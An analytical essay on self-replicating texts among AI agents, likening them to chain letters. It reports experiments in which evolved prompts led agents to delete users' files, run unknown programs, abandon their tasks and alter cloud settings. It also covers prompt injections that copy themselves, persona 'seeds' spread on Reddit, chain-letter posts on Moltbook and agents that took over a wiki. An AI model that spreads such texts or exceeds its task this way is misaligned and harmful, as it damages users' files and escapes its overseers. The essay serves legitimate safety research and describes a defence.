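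Just before the end, the system told the other five agents that their context (everything they could currently see) would soon disappear and gave each of them one more turn to save what mattered. Another model then read the memory files and scored from 0 to 3 how far each agent had adopted the opinion. Only a 3 counted as adoption. For the whale text, an agent that retold the story and asked others to pass it on scored 1, because the score measured whether the agent had made the cause its own. By this standard, most people who copied luck letters would not have counted either. The measure also misses agents that don't write things down, which is apparently why DeepSeek V3.2 scored low on AI welfare.

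Every other model in the comparison took up the benign opinion at least some of the time. In the whale runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents began writing software to analyse whale sounds and planned to contact marine biologists, which they couldn't do without email.

The text about AI supremacy had more serious effects on Gemini 3 Flash. Agents abandoned their tasks, wrote manifestos into shared files and set up start-up scripts to keep the message in place. In just one of 20 trials, an agent went as far as trying to change settings at the cloud service that hosted it. Agents often discussed converting or "purging" teammates who hadn't joined, and some of these discussions were between agents that had started with ordinary instructions. Heylighen lists intolerance of rivals among the traits that help a meme, but luck letters never developed it.

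Most of this spread came directly from the first agent. When the researchers let it contact only one teammate, who could then contact the rest, adoption was much lower, because the teammate usually failed to pass the text on.

### A search that rewarded spreading

The researchers couldn't predict what would persuade an agent, so they had a model, mostly Kimi K2.5, write the texts. It revised the best candidates for about nine rounds in the team setting and up to 14 in the other setting. In the second setting, it also read the conversations in which a text had succeeded or failed, and tried to fix whatever had failed to persuade agents. The model's revisions were more like the work of the clever hoaxer who VanArsdale thinks composed the car story than like a typist's misreading of a faded page.

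The search rewarded spreading in every round, so it can show that some texts spread among these agents, but not how often agents would write such a text without the search. Even with the search, a text meant to make agents send out secret information repeatedly failed on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it had some success on Gemini 3 Flash. The scoring used each text's best run instead of its average, which favoured lucky candidates, so the researchers put the finalists through a longer test before using them.

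### Meetings between strangers

The other setting imitates a large network in which agents meet briefly and then lose all memory of the meeting. The researchers borrowed its layout from OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents. Each agent has its own computer, where it can edit a memory file, which starts empty, and an identity file called SOUL.md, which describes its character and aims. The system inserts the identity file into the agent's standing instructions whenever the agent wakes up.

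The first agent starts with the test text as its entire identity file and meets an agent with OpenClaw's default file. They exchange messages for ten turns each, and then the system wipes the conversation. If the second agent's files now contain the substance of the text and directions likely to make the agent spread it, that agent becomes a carrier and meets a new agent.

A successful text would soon have had too many descendants to follow, so the researchers ran a fixed number of meetings at each step, divided evenly among the current carriers, and recorded the share that succeeded. If that share is p, the reproduction number is p times the number of new agents each carrier meets. At p = 0.5, the number of carriers grows if each one meets more than two new agents.

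A fixed number of meetings also makes it easier for a text to last. The longest runs had 20 meetings per step, and only one had to succeed for the chain to continue. Under those conditions, a text that succeeded in 16% of meetings would have about an even chance of lasting 20 steps. Outside the experiment, if each carrier met five others, the same text would have a reproduction number of 0.8 and die out. The success rate is more informative than the length of the chain.

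### The opinion fades and the request remains

The researchers first ran the opinion texts from the software team through ten hand-overs. Two failed to convince even the first new agent, and the whale text lasted only a few steps. The other three reached the tenth hand-over, but by then the agents barely held the opinion. The researchers tested this by asking the agents ordinary questions related to the opinion. For the AI welfare text, for example, they asked for tips on shutting down an outdated group of AI agents.

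Texts evolved in the chain itself did better, because the search now selected them for preserving the opinion as well as for spreading. Many still lost the opinion over longer runs. A text about the rights of AI systems turned into a custom of treating each new agent as real and writing down that one had met it. Praise for American technology became a remark about the kind of server the agents ran on.

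Although the opinion faded, the success rate did not fall. Carriers kept passing something on, but no longer the opinion the text was written to promote. The Death-Lottery letter had similarly lost its prayer.

Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons for the fading. Agents were reluctant to overwrite the default identity file, so they merged the new text with the file's advice about being helpful and direct. They also retold the message in their own words, and each retelling tended to make it more acceptable to them. The second reason is close to what Sperber and his colleagues call cultural attraction.

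The texts that resisted this drift included instructions to copy at least part of the text word for word. With Gemini 3 Flash, a long text of this kind often replaced the whole identity file. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less likely to change its identity file, so the successful texts spread through additional files. This fits the earlier calculation that exact wording can't spread by selection if almost every copy changes it.

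The researchers credit evolutionary pressure with producing the requests for exact copies. That may be right, but the model writing the texts had been told that they were supposed to spread, so it could have included the requests without that pressure. Counting how many first drafts already contained such a request would help settle this.

### The file that gets read first

Four more texts asked for an action. One told agents to create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, one to alter a programming tool so that it secretly labelled saved files, one to delete files from the user's home folder, and one to download and run a program from an unknown source. All four spread among both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their success rates dropped slightly at the second hand-over, then stayed about the same.

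The table shows the outcomes of the meetings by where the carrier had stored the text. It lists the first agents separately because the researchers had written the text into those agents' identity files.

| Carrier | Share of attempts | Carrier didn't pass it on | Other agent didn't take it up | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | – | 1% | 38% | 61% |
| Text in the identity file | 88% | 23% | 22% | 55% |
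| Text only in other files | 12% | 68% | 14% | 17% |

Most of the gap between 55% and 17% comes from carriers who never brought the text up. When they tried to pass it on, agents with the text in their identity file succeeded about 71% of the time, and those with it only in other files succeeded a little over half the time. If the second group had tried as often as the first, its overall success rate would have been a little over 40% instead of 17%.

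An agent starts every session with its identity file in its context, but it may not open other files, or may open one and see no reason to act on it. Project instruction files such as CLAUDE.md are like the identity file, since a coding agent reads them before it starts work. Luck letters could also be ignored, for example when a reader put one in a drawer, which is one reason they had deadlines.

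### Some altered copies did better

To see how the action texts changed, the researchers ran each through 20 hand-overs, with 20 meetings at every step. Between meetings they deleted every file except the identity file, so the text could survive only there. All four texts lasted to the end.

They then measured how many six-word sequences each surviving copy shared with the original. Most surviving copies of the file-deleting and file-labelling texts were identical to the originals, because altered versions had appeared and died out. The download text lost part of its wording early and kept the rest. Copies of the cryptocurrency text split into two groups, one that no longer resembled the original at all and one that gradually moved away from it.

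The researchers sorted the final copies into strains and tested each strain in 50 new meetings. Some strains of the cryptocurrency and download texts spread better than the originals.

Changes in the successful strains included:

- a statement that a particular agent had introduced the text and could be trusted
- a growing list of the agents who had passed it on
- softer wording, with a condition in place of an order to act at once
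- a new section about why agents might choose to continue the chain

The growing list of agents resembles the list of senders on the older Death-Lottery letters. That list was a nuisance to update on a photocopy, but an agent can add a name without effort.

One strain of the cryptocurrency text also included permission for later agents to change it. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that this may have helped by producing more variants for selection to act on.

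These runs are the part of the study closest to evolution without a breeder, since the agents made the changes themselves, but the evidence is thin. With 50 meetings each, two strains would have to differ by about 20 percentage points before chance became unlikely as the cause, and the best of several strains will usually look better than it is. The researchers also compared whole strains rather than single changes, so a strain with a list of names may have spread because of its softer wording and not because of the list.

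### Which agents accepted which texts

In the software team, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash adopted the AI supremacy text, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. More capable models were more resistant in this test, but the pattern didn't hold in the chain, where GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action texts as Haiku.

The text did not spread along the chain of Sonnet 4.6 agents. Even the first agent, whose identity file contained only the text, refused to follow it, removed it from the file and warned the agent it met. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, but less so when its identity file was blank. Both models treated self-replication as wrong regardless of the text's purpose.

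The search had optimized the texts for Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, so other models may have resisted partly because the texts weren't tailored to them. That probably doesn't fully explain Sonnet 4.6's resistance, since a search aimed directly at it also failed. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the other two were in its fellowship programme, but they report Haiku's weaknesses as plainly as those of rival models.

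Harmful opinions spread less well than benign ones, and no openly harmful opinion spread among Haiku agents in either setting. But Haiku accepted the text that told it to delete a user's files and described this as routine tidying. So a model that rejects a text for sounding harmful may still pass on one that sounds harmless but asks for a harmful action. Inspecting the program before running it also protected some agents, so fewer carried out the download instruction exactly as written.

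An agent's circumstances mattered too:

- Agents with a blank identity file were the most susceptible.
- A detailed personality, such as a pirate or a zen master, gave no protection against the action texts.
- Agents with coding tasks to do spread the texts less, mainly because carriers got absorbed in the work and forgot.
- Agents who thought they were on a social network trusted messages less and took up the texts less often.

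The researchers also built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and tried to evolve texts that could spread through its posts. Some posts persuaded an agent, but the agent diluted the text so much in its own post that no text reached a second agent. Even a harmless text failed to spread. The researchers had some success with Gemini 3 Flash, but only when a downloaded program, rather than the agent, wrote the text into the identity file. The first hand-over then worked about 60% of the time. The program passed on the text without the agent retelling it, much as photocopiers let people pass on luck letters without copying them by hand.

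### One paragraph of warning

The most effective defence was a short warning added to the default identity file about "mind viruses", defined as "patterns of thought or goals that attempt to spread themselves". Agents were to treat a request to do something and pass it on to the next agent as a sign of one, and to refuse. None of the four action texts spread among agents with this warning. In many cases the warned agent persuaded the carrier to remove the text from its own file.

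The researchers then repeated the search against Haiku agents with the warning. After 15 rounds and more than 150 texts, none had spread beyond one agent. Only one text reached a first agent with any reliability, in about 5% of meetings, and it mentioned passing things on much more subtly than the others. The test covered one model and one way of writing texts, so a more skilled attacker might do better.

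People became immune to luck letters largely by copying one, whereas the warned agents were immune before they saw any such text, which is much better for the defender. The warning works because these texts have to ask openly for copies. When the request was weak, carriers stopped passing the text on.

A retention clause would not trigger the warning in this form, since it asks an agent only to leave a line alone, not to send it anywhere. The warning would also miss influence that contains no request. *Thought Virus* (2026) reports that after seemingly unrelated words in a prompt biased one agent, the bias spread through a network of six agents, weakening but persisting. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes the mind-virus study as evidence of a risk that is currently easy to mitigate, but subliminal influence as much harder to filter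 or monitor.

### Why did the texts sound alike?

Many of the evolved texts had a similar voice, whatever they were promoting. They mentioned consciousness and surviving from one session to the next, and some called agents "nodes" or referred to resonance and echoes. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this a "viral persona". If selection produced this persona, its themes should be more common in texts that survived the search than in texts that never went through it.

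To check, the researchers had Kimi K2.5 write ten new texts for each opinion and action, using the same request as in the search. They repeated this with a reworded request that left out hints such as the mention of context being wiped. The table shows how many texts contained each theme.

| Theme | New texts, reworded request | New texts, original request | Texts that did well in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
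| Consciousness and persistence | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Resonance, waves, echoes or mirrors | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| Formal "protocols" | 99% | 85% | 93% |
| Invented technical language | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| Science-fiction "nodes" | 85% | 86% | 79% |
| A coming convergence or unity | 45% | 50% | 14% |

The last two columns show that the search changed little. Five of the six themes moved by less than ten percentage points, though talk of convergence became much rarer. Most of the persona was therefore already in the first drafts. In the model of an instruction pool, it would have come from newly written clauses, not from curators sparing them. The request matters too, as the first two columns show. Hints about wiped context raised the share with consciousness and persistence from 53% to 96%.

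Some other models wrote similar texts when given the reworded request. Consciousness and persistence appeared in 41% of texts by Gemini 3 Flash and 44% of those by Mistral Large, but only 1% of those by Llama 3.3. Llama's texts mostly lacked the other themes too, and the researchers don't know why they differed.

The closest comparison is a finding that Anthropic published in May 2025. When Claude models talked with each other, their conversations often ended up in a state that became known as "spiritual bliss", with a lot of talk about consciousness and resonance, even though no search was rewarding the conversations for spreading. Before any test began on the researchers' copy of Moltbook, six agents (Claude and Gemini models) posted freely to fill it with material, and they also gravitated toward consciousness, digital souls and continuity.

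Cultural attraction explains this better than selection does. Language models seem to return to forms of their own, like the English speakers who turn "dar-ta" into "day-ta". But the resemblance to the bliss state is stronger in vocabulary than in mood. When the researchers looked for the persona in the internal activity of two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, the closest emotions included melancholy and hopelessness or desperation, and the closest characters included an oracle and an echo.

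Even if attraction supplies the themes, selection could also favour them if they help a text spread. To test whether they do, the researchers had a model rewrite the texts without the themes. In the software team, the rewritten texts spread noticeably less, particularly the harmful ones. Texts rewritten to keep the themes also spread less than the originals, though the drop was usually smaller, so some of the loss came from rewriting itself.

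In the chain, removing the themes usually weakened the opinion texts, but the text about American dominance spread better without them. Among the action texts, removing the themes eliminated most of the cryptocurrency text's effect on Gemini 3 Flash but made the download text spread much better among Haiku agents. The themes may help somewhat, especially by making a harmful message more palatable, but texts can spread without them.

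The models may also associate this way of talking with reaching out to others. The researchers found how the models' internal activity differed between themed texts and plain texts with the same message, then strengthened that difference in Gemma and Qwen agents. Agents that had been given a passion for something, such as books, became more likely to write to another agent about it. But the themed texts may have contained stronger appeals to spread the word, so the researchers could have been strengthening that appeal rather than the persona.

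### A company's own attack model

OpenAI describes GPT-Red as a model that attacks its other models by sending a prompt, watching the response and trying again, so that OpenAI can train them to resist the attacks that work. According to Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that GPT-Red had found prompts that made an agent carry out a harmful task and copy the prompt into its own output. In one example, an agent replying to an email included the hidden instruction in its reply, where the recipient's agent might read it.

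The tests took place in simulation, and OpenAI saw no effects outside it. Its examples show one agent making a copy, but not a second agent reading that copy and making another. They therefore give no reproduction number, and most texts on the simulated social network failed at the step of passing from one agent to the next. OpenAI responded by making self-copying one of GPT-Red's explicit goals, so that future models practice refusing it.

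## Has such text appeared among agents outside experiments?

AI-written texts that contain requests to be copied, or that preserve something from one session to the next, have appeared outside experiments since 2025. In most reported cases, people or simple automated accounts copied them. Nobody has followed such a text through a long series of agents that each passed it on because of its content.

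### Personas and the people who post for them

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes ChatGPT users who believed their chatbot had "awakened" as a particular character. Many of them then posted on Reddit on the character's behalf. Lopez calls these characters "Spiral Personas" because their writing keeps returning to spirals, recursion and consciousness.

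The accounts changed in similar ways. Someone with ordinary interests would report an awakening, often in April 2025, and a few weeks later post an introduction followed by a long manifesto that the chatbot had written. By July the chatbot was writing nearly all of the comments on some accounts. Moderators of ordinary forums removed the posts quickly, so users set up their own forums.

Lopez distinguishes several kinds of text, three of which matter here:

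| Text | What it is for | Who is meant to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | A short prompt that brings out a similar persona | Other people's chatbots |
| Spore | A fuller record of one persona, from which a user can restore it in a new chat or on another company's model | Usually the user's own chatbot |
| Manifesto | Long reflections on spirals and consciousness, many of them openly intended for the training data of later models | People, and future models |

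A spore works much like an agent's memory file, except that the user has to save it and paste it in. People shared guides to making spores that were detailed enough for readers with no technical knowledge. Lopez tried a few of the seeds on GPT-5, which people in these forums considered a poor host, and they produced the right sort of persona about half the time.

She found the cases by reading hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts, and avoided AI tools in case a chatbot interfered with the results. She had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the true number was somewhere between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. She said she wasn't very organised about collecting data, and she had been through only about half the forums on one list. By her figure, 190 million people used ChatGPT every day, so even 20,000 people would be only about one in 9,500 of them.

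### Seeds compared with luck letters

One reader of the post suggested the chain letter as an analogy. It fits in one important way, since neither a luck letter nor a seed spreads until a person decides to send it. The luck letter offered money and safety, while the personas offered company and a sense of mattering. Lopez thinks most of these users felt energised and hopeful, and acted partly out of kindness and partly out of a self-importance the chatbot had encouraged. Another reader thought they might simply see themselves as giving humanitarian aid to fellow beings in trouble.

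But a luck letter's persuasion is all on the page and is the same for every reader. Most seeds only describe or evoke a character, and the persuasion comes later, in conversations that can go on for weeks and adapt to the person. A seed can do without a copying clause because the chatbot can generate its own suggestion to post the seed. A seed without that clause isn't a chain letter by VanArsdale's definition, although the seed and the conversation together function as one.

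This also makes inheritance much looser than it was for photocopied letters. A seed can pass from user to user word for word, but each chatbot then writes its own manifesto. Lopez could not tell how much the personas shared an ideology and how much their writing merely had similar themes. When she asked several models to translate a message written entirely in emoji and symbols, they agreed only on its rough meaning.

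Some users even copied text they presumably couldn't read, much as copyists of luck letters had done with "F.E.G.E." Two chatbots, whose users were pasting messages back and forth between them, switched mid-conversation to base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits that looks like gibberish. The chatbots encoded the text without a program, so parts of it came out corrupted and the spelling got worse.

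### Did the seeds recruit people, or did the chatbot?

Like the clauses in an instruction pool, new personas could arise from scratch or by copying. A chatbot could take on the role without a seed, or someone could paste in a seed from another user's post.

Lopez has some evidence of copying. In the few transcripts she found, the user had often started with a seed. But people who publish their transcripts may be the ones most likely to look for seeds.

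The dates point more towards the chatbot. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and only a few until the start of April, when they suddenly became common. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 27 March. According to Lopez, GPT-4o started the vast majority of cases and was nearly the only model that adopted such a persona spontaneously. Activity fell noticeably in August, after OpenAI retired the model on the 7th. OpenAI brought it back a few days later because users campaigned for it, but many suspected the restored version was weaker.

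But the phenomenon continued after GPT-4o was withdrawn. Lopez found cases that seemed to have started after 7 August, and when a reader asked about the rate, she said it still seemed to be increasing, though not as fast as before August. Seeds may have kept the phenomenon going, since they still worked on GPT-5 at least some of the time, but the return of GPT-4o may also have helped. The dates suggest that GPT-4o drove much of the growth, but they don't show how far the seeds could have spread on their own. The slowdown may also have had other causes, since Lopez describes users who came to their senses when a chatbot told them too blatant a lie.

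### Doubts about the report

Several readers questioned whether "parasitic" was the right word. Lopez uses it only where the persona harms the user, which she believes is true of most cases, mainly because the chatbot reinforces false beliefs. One reader called that claim deeply unsupported and asked whether she had data. She had decided not to analyse individual users' delusions in public, partly to protect them, so nobody else can check her judgment case by case.

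One reader made the more basic objection that nobody can predict which texts will spread without knowing which of their features influence people's choices, and that the post includes little about what the users believed. The same criticism applies to VanArsdale's explanations of why some luck letters succeeded, although he could compare letters from several decades. Another reader replied that it was refreshing to see the copying described without the beliefs, because the personas that spread well will claim to be sentient whether or not they are.

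Others doubted that a chatbot could be the driving force. One compared it to a convex mirror that enlarges the user's own half-formed ideas. Another pointed out that nothing in ChatGPT's training had rewarded it for getting users to spread a text, so it would be odd if the model had learned to do that.

The replies also describe some small experiments. One person wrote a seed modelled on Lopez's examples and found that it worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another, who had been through such an episode, reported that a persona's "sigil", a short string of symbols, brought it back on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, though models that reason at length before answering soon dropped the persona. These are anecdotes from people who already knew what to look for.

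Later writing has added little new evidence. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes a search of Reddit in nearly the same words as Lopez, so it is probably the same research. *Persona Parasitology* notes that the discussion had been mostly descriptive and asks what the comparison with parasites would predict. The comparison with luck letters predicts that seeds with a clear request for copies, or with better bait, should make up a growing share of the seeds in circulation. Testing this would take a dated collection of seeds that includes the ones nobody reposted.

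### Requests for copies on Moltbook

Moltbook, a site resembling Reddit that opened in January 2026, lets agents copy text from each other without a person pasting it. It has thousands of small forums called "submolts". Many of its members run on OpenClaw, the program whose layout Papadopoulos and colleagues borrowed for their chain of meetings.

Posts with instructions for other agents are common there. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a count in which 18.4% of posts contained language urging readers to act. Posts with requests to spread them are much rarer. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched a collection of 1.4 million posts up to 18 March 2026. They first removed every post that mentioned "mbc-20", a token that spammers were promoting, which halved the collection. A search for phrases such as "repost this" or "modify your soul" then narrowed it to about 35,000 posts. Claude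 Sonnet 4.6 judged that about 2,000 of these, from 400 authors, were really trying to propagate something. That is roughly one in 350 of the posts that didn't mention mbc-20.

To see whether any of these had spread, the researchers looked for other posts with the same links or unusual names, the same run of ten words, or a similar overall meaning. Of the several groups of matching posts that at first looked like successful spread, nearly all were written almost entirely by one account or a handful.

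The clearest example is an invitation to a forum called m/askmoltys. It asked agents to write one post there about daily life with their human, and from then on to post nowhere else. It also asked them to add its full text to the end of all their future posts and to save the rule in their memory. Detailed instructions for posting and commenting followed. The invitation is a complete chain letter with a retention clause, and almost the only reason it gave agents to obey was that they should not ignore their "queen".

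Seven accounts, which posted at the same regular intervals and probably belonged to one person, wrote the great majority of the posts about the forum. Some other agents followed the instructions, but when the seven accounts stopped posting, the other posts soon stopped too. The text had therefore spread from the original accounts to a first set of readers and no further.

The retention clause evidently failed too, since an agent that had saved the rule and followed it would have kept adding the invitation to its posts. Either the agents never saved the rule, or they saved it and later ignored it. Both seem plausible, because carriers in the laboratory chain usually failed to pass on a text stored outside their identity file. Agents' files on Moltbook are private, so the posts can't show which happened.

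The exception was "Crustafarianism", a mock religion about shedding one's shell. Its posts asked agents to spread the message to other chat services and to their owners' social networks. They recommended approaching agents who were asking about memory, identity or purpose. Luck letters had similarly come to ask readers to send copies to friends who needed good luck.

Crustafarianism also had an installation command, which replaced the agent's identity and memory files with the religion's own versions. One account wrote most of the posts, but other agents posted more than in the other groups and continued briefly after that account slowed down. Other agents wrote fewer than ten of the posts that included the command. The religion was well known among people, so some owners may have told their agents to join.

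The number of posts is a poor guide to how many agents ran the command, because an agent could have installed the files without mentioning it. Papadopoulos and colleagues suspect that the files either weren't designed to make agents recruit others or didn't work as planned. They cite *ClawWorm*, which studied texts that spread between OpenClaw agents through installed skills, but in an experiment rather than in ordinary use.

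### How much of Moltbook did people write?

People's influence on a Moltbook post can range from very slight to total. *When Agents Talk* (2026) says the agents are not fully autonomous, because they carry out instructions that people wrote into their configuration. Some posts may not come from a language model, since anyone can write a program that posts the same thing every hour. An account's name is also uncertain evidence of who wrote a post, because *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Papadopoulos and colleagues draw on *The Moltbook Illusion* to conclude that people with bots produced much of the behaviour that had seemed to emerge from the agents.

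Studies of the site's structure agree that text did not spread easily from agent to agent there. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites one finding that agents mostly broadcast, with far less back-and-forth than on Reddit or Bluesky, and another that coordinated activity came in bursts from a few sources. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* cites a study in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. Most requests for copies probably got little attention.

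The search for self-spreading posts covered only the site's first weeks and could miss requests that didn't use the chosen phrases. It also left out the "mbc-20" posts, by far the most repeated material on the site, on the assumption that spammers were responsible. That was reasonable, but it means nobody checked whether some agents had joined in. A search of public posts also can't find a plain retention clause, such as an instruction in a memory file to keep that instruction, because the clause need not appear in a post.

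### Notes on a German wiki

*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Reuters, 4 September 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had turned a German-language wiki for programmers into a message board for one another. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found roughly 17,000 posts there, according to *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents tried to keep their notes available, according to *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* (Outlook Business). OpenAI has since acknowledged the episode.

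### Author, habit or selection?

A text may seem to protect itself for three different reasons. An author may have wanted it kept. The model may tend to write such text regardless of who reads it. Or curators and readers may have kept and copied it slightly more often than other texts over many generations, until it became common.

These explanations should leave different traces. If an author is responsible, the text should be traceable to someone with a purpose and become less common when that person stops promoting it. If the wording comes from a habit of the model, it should appear in new texts by agents that have never seen the old ones, and it should change when the model changes. If selection is responsible, the wording should be more common among old texts than among new ones.

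| Case | An author wanted it kept or copied | The model tends to write it | Repeated selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas on Reddit | Supported: users tested seeds and posted them on purpose | Strongly supported | Possible, but nobody has traced a line of copies |
| Requests on Moltbook | Strongly supported: a few accounts wrote most of them | Some support, from the themes of the posts | Evidence against it up to March 2026 |
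| Notes on the German wiki | Supported, with the agents as authors | Some support | No evidence |

The best evidence of a habit among the Reddit personas is that similar ideas arose separately. Users were upset to find other people posting insights they had thought were private to them and their chatbot, and accused each other of copying. Many personas also used the word "ache" for the loss of everything when a chat ends, and Lopez was surprised at how often it seemed to have come up independently. She hoped to find out whether the personas had converged on the word or picked it up from one another.

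A reader pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models whose conversations drifted into "spiritual bliss", was unlikely to have learned from anything written after January 2025, while GPT-4o's talk of spirals became noticeable only in April. The reader concluded that Claude must have arrived at much the same themes without GPT-4o's influence. This isn't conclusive, because both models could have learned from older writing. Another reader listed several earlier chatbots and online projects that already had parts of the persona.

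Papadopoulos and colleagues noticed that Lopez's personas resembled the texts in their own experiments, where most of the shared themes were already in the first drafts. In both settings, the model seems to have introduced the talk of persistence before any reader could favour it. The intention to spread it came from the users, and the seeds they tested and reposted may also have gone through some selection. Without the seeds that failed, nobody can tell how much selection there was.

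Little of what happened on Moltbook needs selection to explain it. The m/askmoltys text was everywhere while the seven accounts were posting and almost nowhere afterwards, as would be expected if a determined author was spreading it. The model's habits may explain the style of some posts. One of Lopez's readers noticed that an agent calling for private channels between agents signed its messages with the alchemical symbol for fire, which the Reddit personas often used. That could equally mean that the agent's owner had read about those personas.

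The wiki notes can be explained without selection or a self-protecting clause. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes the agents as working together on a web research test, so they had a use for the notes and a reason to keep them. This probably happened more than once, because Fortune's *OpenAI rogue AI agents reached 12 more websites* (2026) reports that researchers later found more affected sites. If the same kind of agent leaves notes wherever it can, leaving them is a habit of the model on that kind of task. That doesn't show whether some notes lasted longer because of their wording.

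Selection could still act more slowly, through training data. One reader of Lopez's post argued that the personas could truly evolve only if people's posts became training data for the next model. A text that led people to post it often would then shape what the next model wrote, and the cycle could repeat. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention the same possibility as a way for self-spreading ideas to arise without anyone designing them. Lopez recommended that AI companies remove writing about the Spiral from their training data, which would also be a useful test. If a model trained without those posts still wrote about spirals, flames and the ache of a chat ending, the habit can't have come from the posts.
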